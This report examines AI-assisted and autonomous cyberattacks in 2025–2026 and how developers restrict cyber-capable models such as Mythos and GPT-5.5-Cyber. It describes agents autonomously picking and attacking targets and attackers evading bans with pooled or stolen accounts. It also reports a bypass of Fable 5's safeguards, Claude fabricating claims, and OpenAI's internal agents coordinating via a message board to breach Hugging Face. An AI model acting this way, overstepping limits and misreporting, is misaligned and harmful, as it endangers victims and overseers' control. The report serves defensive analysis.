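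The campaign doesn't show how much uplift Claude gave the group, because nobody knows how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without it. The group used mostly public security tools, so Claude probably saved it labour more than it gave it new methods. Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially run attacks on this scale, which was a bold inference because professionals had built and supervised the software in this case.

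### The criminals' zero-day exploit

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent cybercriminals had worked together to plan a mass attack on users of a popular system administration tool. Google does not name the criminals or the tool, so outsiders can't check who was behind the plan.

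Google has "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit. The code had a textbook layout, many tutorial-style explanatory comments, and a severity rating that a model had apparently invented. These features are good evidence that a model wrote at least some of the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit. As further evidence that a model found it, Google cites the type of flaw, a mistake in the software's logic. Language models are good at spotting such mistakes and conventional scanners tend to miss them, but a careful human reader might also have spotted this one.

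The criminals planned the operation themselves, and the exploit would have worked only if they had valid login details for their targets. Google doesn't estimate how much of the work AI did. It doesn't believe its own Gemini model was involved and doesn't name another, so it is unclear whether the criminals used a closed or an open-weight model.

The exploit may never have harmed anyone. Google told the tool's developer about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals also made errors that probably interfered with the exploit's use. Both could be true, since code that works in a test can still fail in a mass attack.

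Most large AI developers treat help with zero-days as a major warning sign, so the case matters even without victims. But it isn't clear that AI gave these criminals a new ability. Prominent groups may already be able to find or buy zero-days, in which case AI may only have made this one cheaper to obtain.

### One operator and DeepSeek

An AI agent exposed the next operation by accidentally making its operator's working folder available on the internet. In it, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attack programs, target lists and records of the agent's work. They published their findings on 30 July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*.

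Unit 42 attributes the operation to a Chinese-speaking security researcher in Zhuhai, based partly on code the person had published under an alias. IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) says the attacker was believed to be working alone. This attribution has the best published support of the four because investigators could read the attacker's files.

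The operator mainly used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, connected to free AI agent software. The model's weights are public, but the operator used it through DeepSeek's online service. The files also showed tests of several other Chinese models and of coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for systems running one product, found 84 and identified one as vulnerable, but couldn't break in. It decided the product wasn't worth more effort, compared others by how widely people used them, and picked a new one. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 possible targets in China, checked the software version on roughly 40 and attacked the three that looked vulnerable. Those attacks failed too, and a scan of about 50 more systems found no way in.

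According to UT Austin, the operator sent the agent a single instruction and had no further involvement. Unit 42 says only that it could not recover any further instructions. Either way, the agent seems to have chosen its own targets, whereas GTG-1002's operators chose the targets themselves rather than leaving that to Claude.

The operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations, running commands on 11 other systems and returning to a Malaysian government body over several days. Unit 42's count of more than 460 attempted targets covers both the manual and autonomous work, although IANS presents it as the agent's alone.

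All the confirmed harm therefore came from the manual attacks, though AI may have helped with those too. The operator had built a service that used DeepSeek to pick out promising new flaws from public announcements. The operator also appears to have used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in folders that held attack code, but no chat records survived. The victim count may be too low because the operator had deleted a list of other targets.

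Unit 42 writes that the agent did hundreds of hours of work in minutes. That estimate seems too high for checking about 40 systems, which an ordinary script could also do quickly. Choosing between products would have taken a person longer, but probably a day or two at most. Unit 42 also argues that the agent failed only narrowly, because the targets' settings happened to block it. But those settings are part of a system's defences, and the agent's only response to them was to look for another target.

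### Four days in Taiwan's government systems

On 12 August 2026, the Israeli security firm Dream published research on an intrusion into an Asian government's systems. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the attackers compromised 85 government accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also got into connected organisations, including a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) identifies the government as Taiwan's. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the incident and said its monitoring staff had first noticed unusual activity in July.

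Up to eight AI agents worked at the same time, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*. They researched the targets, found and exploited weaknesses, and assessed earlier attacks to improve later ones. SecureWorld's headline calls the attack fully autonomous, but its article describes "minimal human steering". OODA Loop calls the attack "near-autonomous".

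Anthropic could see when GTG-1002's operators intervened because their instructions passed through its service. An investigator who has only the traces of an attack can show that software acted quickly and changed its approach, but may not be able to tell whether a person was directing it.

Dream did not name a group or a state. Its main clue is the attackers' use of simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. People in Singapore and Malaysia also use it, and attackers sometimes plant false clues. Even if the attackers were in mainland China, the script would not show whether they were an intelligence agency, a contractor, a criminal or a lone operator like the one in Zhuhai. Taiwan's personnel records and energy companies would certainly interest the Chinese state, so its involvement is plausible, but a motive is not evidence of involvement. OODA Loop's headline calls the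 hacker "China-linked", which is about the strongest description the evidence supports.

Attackers had used an AI agent against a government before the Taiwan case. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. The group used an AI agent to help at each stage from the first break-in to movement inside the networks, and in some cases it stole data. The Taiwan case may have been new in that people did less of the work.

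### What AI changed for each kind of attacker

A state already has trained hackers, so it gains mainly by having each of them supervise more work. GTG-1002 pursued several targets at once, and its operators spent minutes on decisions that followed hours of work by Claude. But spies usually want information from particular organisations, so they can't switch to an easier victim, and they lose more if the target discovers them. They therefore have good reason to keep people in charge of the important decisions, even when an agent could continue without them.

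Criminals can take whichever victims are easiest, so speed helps them more. The zero-day case is weak evidence of this because the attack may never have happened. Google researchers found a better example, which the technology site ITPro reported in September. A criminal group, named by SecurityWeek as TeamPCP, used an AI coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of thousands of login details in less than six hours. A company that checks its security alerts once a day might not notice a theft like this until it was over.

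With access to a frontier model, an individual can attack many more targets. The Zhuhai operator's agent had no confirmed success, but Anthropic described more effective operations in its September 2026 report, including one by a lone activist.

| Attacker | What Claude helped with | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies whose methods match those of a known state-linked group | Phishing, work inside victims' networks, sorting stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted; email taken from at least eight |
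| Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters | Finding login details, exploring networks, copying data | In one case, access tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching for unknown flaws around the clock, researching foreign governments | About 50 organisations targeted; more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
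| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Most stages of attacks on political parties, media and think tanks | At least four websites breached; about 140,000 records taken, some showing people's political opinions |

The undergraduates' work is the most surprising, because few groups could previously have produced a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Anthropic reports that the students confirmed several of the flaws in their own laboratory, but doesn't say that all of them were real. One of the students had been an intern at a security company, so they weren't beginners.

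The hacktivist probably gained the most over what one person could have done alone. This person built scanning software and used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw, which again suggests some existing skill. The contrast with the Zhuhai operator may be partly due to a stronger model. It may also be due to how the cases were selected, since Anthropic chose its most notable ones, whereas Unit 42 came across an operator whose agent had made a mistake.

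### Which providers could have stopped them

Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 from using Claude. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and the authorities. But by then the group had broken into several organisations. Banning an account doesn't remove an intruder from a victim's network, and other teams may already have had the access they needed.

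DeepSeek could have banned the Zhuhai operator from its online service, but that might not have achieved much, because the operator had already set up several other Chinese models and could have run DeepSeek's open weights on another company's computers. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it believed belonged to the operator. Unit 42 thinks these controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. If so, OpenAI's safeguards kept its models out of the attack but did not prevent it, though they may have left the attacker with a weaker tool.

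If the criminals in the zero-day case used a closed model, its provider might have noticed them developing the exploit. If they ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider could have noticed. The same applies to the agents used against Taiwan. In both cases, based on the public evidence, defenders played a bigger role than model providers. Google found the exploit and got the flaw fixed, and Taiwan's monitoring staff noticed the intrusion.

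Bans also work less well against attackers who expect them. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that groups linked to China were trying to automate account creation and pool many accounts. Losing one account then does little to disrupt them. Others steal access from paying customers, who are then charged for the attack. The hacktivist Anthropic described used stolen access keys for a month.

Withholding a model seems to have worked better so far. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the cases it investigated up to August 2026. One Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, including attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed each time. This evidence covers only the misuse that Anthropic detected.

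Strict safeguards can also hinder defenders. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the AI company Hugging Face asked a closed model for help when an autonomous agent attacked the company in July. The model refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open-weight Chinese model.

### The case for human skill, and the attacks since September

Sceptics argue that skilled people were still essential to these operations. The NCSC predicted this in its 2025 forecast, and the Surrey specialists were still doubtful about AI's abilities in August 2026. GTG-1002 is good evidence for the sceptics' view, because professionals built its software, chose its targets and checked Claude's fabricated claims. The Zhuhai operator is better evidence, because the same person attacked with and without the agent's direction, and only the manual attacks had confirmed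 success. The agent and the operator attacked different products, so this wasn't a fair test, but it is the closest to a comparison that these four cases offer.

One weakness in the argument is that somebody only has to build the software once. GTG-1002 needed experts to develop its system in 2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that anyone could download agent software that did much of the same work. Skill remains essential for writing the software but matters much less for using it. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Forlini that open models may be harder to set up than closed ones, so users still face some technical obstacles.

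Forlini reports that a hacker's agents began an attack on 25 September. Over the following weeks, they tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker did no further work after starting the agents, which used about $5,000 worth of tokens from DeepSeek and Claude, or roughly $50 per company breached.

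More than nine in ten attempts failed, but each cost only about $4. That success rate would be very poor for a spy who needs one particular ministry's files, but it is more than enough for a criminal who will accept any victim. $5,000 is within the budget of the individual professionals at RAND's second level. At the same rate, an amateur with $1,000 could expect about 20 breaches, assuming they could get the same software running, which the hacker's results don't establish.

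In October, an autonomous agent attacked the coding platform OpenCode for at least 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and spent their money, and some lost as much as $1,700.

In November, Google described what its analysts believe was the first attack run by AI from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the system monitored widely used software for security fixes, identified the flaws they repaired, wrote exploits and used them without human approval. Data on its server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Google based its attribution on Russian-language comments in the code and named no group or state, so its evidence has much the same limits as Dream's.

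If Google is right, the attack on Taiwan was not fully autonomous by Google's definition. Companies can keep announcing firsts because they define autonomy differently. Anthropic's first was an attack carried out largely without people, while Google required that no person take part at any stage of the intrusion. Even under Google's definition, somebody had to set the system up, and one of its files included instructions on where to enter the access keys for AI models. The system combined frontier models with others that ran on local computers, so a ban by one provider might have slowed it but not stopped it.

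This case counts strongly against the sceptics, because the system automated the steps that GTG-1002's operators had kept for themselves. It is less informative about well-defended networks, because the system worked by reaching websites before their owners had installed a published fix, and Google found that tools of this kind left plenty of evidence behind. AI-written exploits also often fail. After fixes for two flaws were released in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most didn't work.

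Google also counted 22 zero-days that attackers used in August, compared with 11 per month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight per month in 2025. When the NCSC's chief gave his warning, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation, and this count is some of the first evidence of one. One month could be a fluke, and better detection would also raise the count. The figure doesn't show how many of the 22 involved AI.

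Official reports from late November are consistent with this. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that the Swiss cybersecurity agency confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though without major disruption. Nobody has established who was responsible. The four-in-five success rate is unrealistically high, because the victims came forward voluntarily and organisations are less likely to notice or report failed attacks. The success rate of about 8% for attempts on the 1,200 websites is a better guide.

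Italy's national incident response team said it had seen agents break into large numbers of systems within hours. Britain's NCSC reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, though The Hacker News gives no figures. The NCSC found that the agents were using old weaknesses, such as missing passwords and login details that programmers had left in public code. Attackers never needed much skill to exploit these. Many careless organisations escaped attack because no person had taken the time to look for such weaknesses, but an agent can check thousands of organisations for a few dollars each.

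## Claude Mythos Preview and access limited to vetted users

Anthropic banned GTG-1002 only after the group had broken into several organisations. In April 2026, the company instead gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to users it had chosen in advance.

### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic had spent several weeks using the model to look for flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reports thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of these without human steering and wrote exploits for many of them. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times.

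Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at programming and reasoning. The company therefore couldn't remove the hacking ability and sell the model without it. It needed safeguards that could tell harmful requests from ordinary programming or legitimate security work, and it didn't think it had them. It planned to test new safeguards first on a weaker Opus model, where a failure would do less damage.

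Anthropic also expected other companies to build similar models before long, so it set up Project Glasswing to help defenders find and fix as many flaws as they could before attackers had anything as good. The eleven launch partners were seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, or roughly $2 million per organisation, and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

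On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was admitting about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the added industries. Each new member had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

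In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the release came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

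Fable 5 handed some risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's Dianne Penn said the company was being deliberately conservative, so some legitimate security work would also go to Opus 4.8 (Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026). That may explain Anthropic's quick change of position, since a safeguard that blocks too much is easier to build than the precise kind it had described as a major challenge.

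### What AISI measured

AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It passed more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* It presumably did at least as well on AISI's easiest tasks, which suit technical people with little security knowledge. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks.

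The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the expert tasks and only 2.5 million on the easier ones. With equal limits, the gap between apprentice and expert work would probably be wider.

RAND's retest showed that publicly available models already had the easier skills, which are mostly what a beginner needs to attack neglected systems. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore did little to limit such beginners. It mattered more for anyone who needed expert-level work, such as a criminal group trying to break into well-maintained software.

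In April, the first version of Claude Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps, six more than Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI reported that a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten. The difference between three and six successes out of ten could easily be due to chance, but the first version had never finished Cooling Tower, so the improvement is probably real.

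Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also found a large difference between an early internal version and the one Glasswing members received. On its index of cyber ability, the members' version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025.

AISI estimates the pace of progress from models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then had time horizons well above even the faster trend.

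The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out of the data. AISI also compares it with METR's results for general software tasks, which imply a doubling every 4.2 months. AISI has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test could show that the model had beaten the trend but not by how much. AISI didn't know whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

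### What $100,000 bought

Approved users still pay for their usage, and the hardest work can be expensive. In July, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a way to prove who sent a message or file) designed to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the finding affects no system in use.

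One researcher worked on the HAWK attack with the model over a week, at a cost of roughly $100,000 in usage fees, according to Anthropic. The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model needed 60 hours to halve HAWK's key strength, which works out to about $1,700 an hour. A second result, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, cost about the same in total.

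On RAND's scale, $100,000 is a hundred times an amateur's budget and ten times an individual professional's. A crime syndicate could afford it, and a standard state operation could pay for a hundred such projects. The cost figures cover two projects that worked, and an attacker would also have to pay for the ones that failed.

The cost barrier is getting lower because Mythos 5.2, released in November, costs 68% less per token than Mythos Preview did. If Anthropic calculated the HAWK cost at list prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $32,000 with Mythos 5.2, still more than three times the professional's budget.

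Most attackers have no use for new mathematics, though. The hacker whose agents broke into about 100 companies in the autumn spent roughly $50 on each company. Money mainly limits who can search well-studied systems for flaws that experts have missed, which few people outside wealthy organisations could do before. Expertise is also still needed. An Anthropic researcher helped develop the HAWK attack, and another built the scaffolding for the AES result before the model did the rest alone.

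In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) relays Drew Breunig's argument from AISI's results, which kept improving as the model used more tokens. Breunig reasons that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays, a defender has to spend more on looking for them than attackers will. This is a bit too simple, because the maintainers of a shared program can fix a flaw once for all its users, and those users can split the cost. The argument fits better for an organisation that runs its own unusual software and has nobody to share the cost with.

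### OpenAI's verification programme

OpenAI had started vetting users two months before Glasswing, through a programme announced in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. This was a much wider group than the 40 or so organisations with access to Mythos Preview, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI argued in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate.

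In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI initially chose some of the same companies. Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's launch partners, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) also lists them. OpenAI first released GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, to a limited group of vetted companies and researchers.

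OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows what each level of access changed in May. When asked to demonstrate a publicly known flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered defensive help. For a verified user, it wrote the demonstration but would not use it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber would write it and use it against a live system. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable than the public model, so vetting mostly changed what users were permitted to do.

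In August OpenAI divided its programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around its general models, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version carried out requests for advanced work such as developing exploits. The public GPT-5.6 Sol did so 1.5% of the time, the Blue version 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, 95.0%. Blue may help a lot with everyday defence, but it hardly differs from the public model on the riskiest requests. An impostor would therefore gain far more from passing the checks for Red than those for Blue.

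Those checks cover the applicant's identity and account security. Users also have to accept monitoring and limits on what they may do, and make a legal declaration that their work is authorised. Since September, OpenAI has required individual members to log in with a hardware security key.

OpenAI's latest specialist model reached fewer people at first. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced the model on 5 November, initially for selected Daybreak Red customers only. In OpenAI's tests, the model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rated the model "Critical", a level above "High" on its own risk scale.

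A Critical rating doesn't by itself keep a model from the public. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra, the model behind GPT-6 Cyber, after safety tests showed critical hacking abilities. About a month later, it released Astra broadly with stronger restrictions. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

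### Who passes Anthropic's checks

Anthropic began its own Cyber Verification Program in the spring and expanded it on 6 October, when it also announced that Glasswing members would move into the highest of the three tiers described in its *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised attacks that test a system's security, including writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
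| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main checks | Identity or business registration; description of the work | Also evidence of a real testing team and a declaration that staff have passed background checks | Also authority to test such systems; review together with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None |

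Individuals prove who they are with a physical identity document, and Anthropic may also ask for a live photograph. Organisations applying for the upper tiers must name their testing team or show accreditation, professional certificates or past work. Anthropic generally keeps records of what approved users do to look for misuse.

The checks exclude some honest people. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however skilled. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work, which rules out most new firms. A company with no testers of its own has to rely on an outside firm that has passed the checks. Security teams in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude can't apply. Free accounts don't qualify either, but a basic paid plan is enough for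 Defense Access.

Verification also leaves some risks. Organisations "attest" to many of their security measures, meaning they declare that the measures exist. An employee with a clean record can still misuse a legitimate account, and RAND puts insiders on the same level as crime syndicates. Confirming a person's identity also doesn't establish that they have permission to attack a particular system. OpenAI has acknowledged that wider access depends on more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

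These checks should work well against amateurs, most of whom couldn't prove they have a testing team. They will probably also deter many criminals, who would have to give their names. A state agency has more time and more ways to obtain convincing documents or recruit someone who already has access.

### One model, sold as Fable and Mythos

On 9 November Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2 because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for approved users. Both cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) describes Mythos as limited to authorised organisations, but individuals with Defense Access can also use it.

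Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't unlock everything. The safeguards for biology stay on, and biomedical researchers apply through a separate programme.

This is a big change from April, when the public had no access to Mythos Preview. Anyone can now use the same underlying model as approved users, with safeguards instead of vetting to prevent misuse. The public gets a much better programming tool, but someone who found a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have most of what Mythos offers without applying for access. It is encouraging that no cyber misuse had been detected on either family of models up to August, though the US government had suspended both for part of the summer.

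### From finding a flaw to fixing it

The argument for a head start assumes that defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them. Defenders have found flaws quickly. Anthropic wrote in a progress report on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

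Fixing them was much slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by 22 May | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security experts | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
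| Fixed | 75 |

The reported flaws include about 175 that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Only 14% of all the reported flaws had a fix. Anthropic points out that it had sent many of the reports recently and might have missed some unannounced fixes. But it accepts that the maintainers had too much work, and some had asked it to slow down.

Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Every organisation using the software must then install the patch, and Verizon found that the median time to fully fix a critical flaw was 43 days. Together these add up to about two months, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of flaws.

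Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, as the automated system that Google described in November did. Many new fixes at once therefore protect organisations that update quickly but may expose those that update slowly. Three security bodies, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, warned in a joint report that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" by attackers using AI to find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them, CyberScoop reported.

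Leaving the flaws alone would be no better, since attackers with a similar model would find many of them anyway. But the value of the head start depends on how long it lasts, and by one measure it was very short. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GPT-5.5 also finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. Fable 5 followed nine weeks after the April announcement.

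But both of those public models had safeguards, so an attacker could not freely use their full abilities. A better measure is the delay before someone can download a comparable model and remove its safeguards. AISI put the gap between open-weight and leading closed models at four to seven months. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months of June.

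A head start of a few months is enough for a browser maker that controls its own updates to fix its flaws. Companies fixing their own code can also move quickly. Anthropic's Claude Security tool, running on a public model, helped them patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Hospitals and councils running old systems may need years. The head start was probably still worthwhile, mainly because so many people use the same browsers and operating systems and receive the fixes automatically.

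### Choosing which defenders go first

Anthropic's focus on shared software makes sense for the same reason. A small charity gains more from a safer operating system than from access to a model it has no staff to use. But Project Glasswing doesn't cover the charity's own website and login settings, and recent attacks have mostly exploited weaknesses in things like these. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber capabilities, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

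In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). In September OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services. The training and support may matter most, because a small water company given a list of 300 flaws still needs someone to fix them.

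Selective access also affects competition. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and security companies were anxious to get frontier models into their products. A security company with early access can find flaws that its rivals can't, and customers may leave those rivals even if their products are otherwise as good. Restricting a model protects the public, but it also benefits the developer by making access something valuable to sell.

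Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies choose users fairly. OpenAI's preference for published, objective criteria partly addresses this, and Anthropic's detailed list of requirements is an improvement on the invitations of April. But OpenAI still hand-picked the first users of GPT-6 Cyber, and Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be best placed to run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. So far, the main outside involvement in its verification programme is the US government's role in reviewing applications for Specialized Access. This adds oversight, but a power company outside the US might not want its application to depend on the US government.

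### Stolen credentials

Each approved user is another person whose credentials an attacker could steal. Suppose that 200 organisations each give 50 people access, and that each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having their credentials stolen in a given year. With these invented numbers, the chance of at least one theft a year is 63%. With 25 people per organisation, it falls to 39%. Anthropic's limits on the number of approved users therefore reduce the risk, but the risk grows with every organisation it admits.

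Theft of this kind does happen. The French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report, for example, used stolen keys for a month.

Both developers have responded by making credentials harder to steal or less useful once stolen. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December it will no longer allow long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. A thief could still do a lot of harm before a stolen key expires, since Mythos Preview needed only 60 hours for the HAWK attack. But unlike someone who has stolen the weights, a thief who uses a company's account leaves records with the developer, which can shut the account down.

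### Stronger models inside the laboratories

The most capable models now have no outside users. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who know about the companies' internal debates. They say both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release the models safely. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

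The sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't examine the tests. The models' abilities are easier to confirm, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had remained unproven for more than 150 years.

One proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be the strictest possible barrier for most attackers, because amateurs and ordinary criminals couldn't apply for access or steal a customer's key. An intelligence agency could still try to steal the weights or recruit an employee, and it would gain more than before, because the stolen model would be further ahead of anything its targets could use to defend themselves.

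Keeping a model inside the company also doesn't prevent accidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI and ran on unreleased models that no outside attacker had access to. Two OpenAI employees later said the agents had set up a message board where they shared information about flaws they found, which eventually helped them break in. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay releases.

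Companies could also sell what these models produce, for example through products for science or business, without letting customers direct the models. Anthropic's verification programme can already approve a defensive security product whose users never give the model instructions or see its raw output. Such products would give attackers much less to misuse, but defenders would depend on the developer, or a company it has approved, to choose which problems to work on.

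## The June 2026 US order that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to override the company's decision about who could use two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Export controls are rules on what technology American companies may supply to foreigners.

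### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. A person close to the company, quoted in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, said Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government and had its approval for the launch. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised concerns with senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws.

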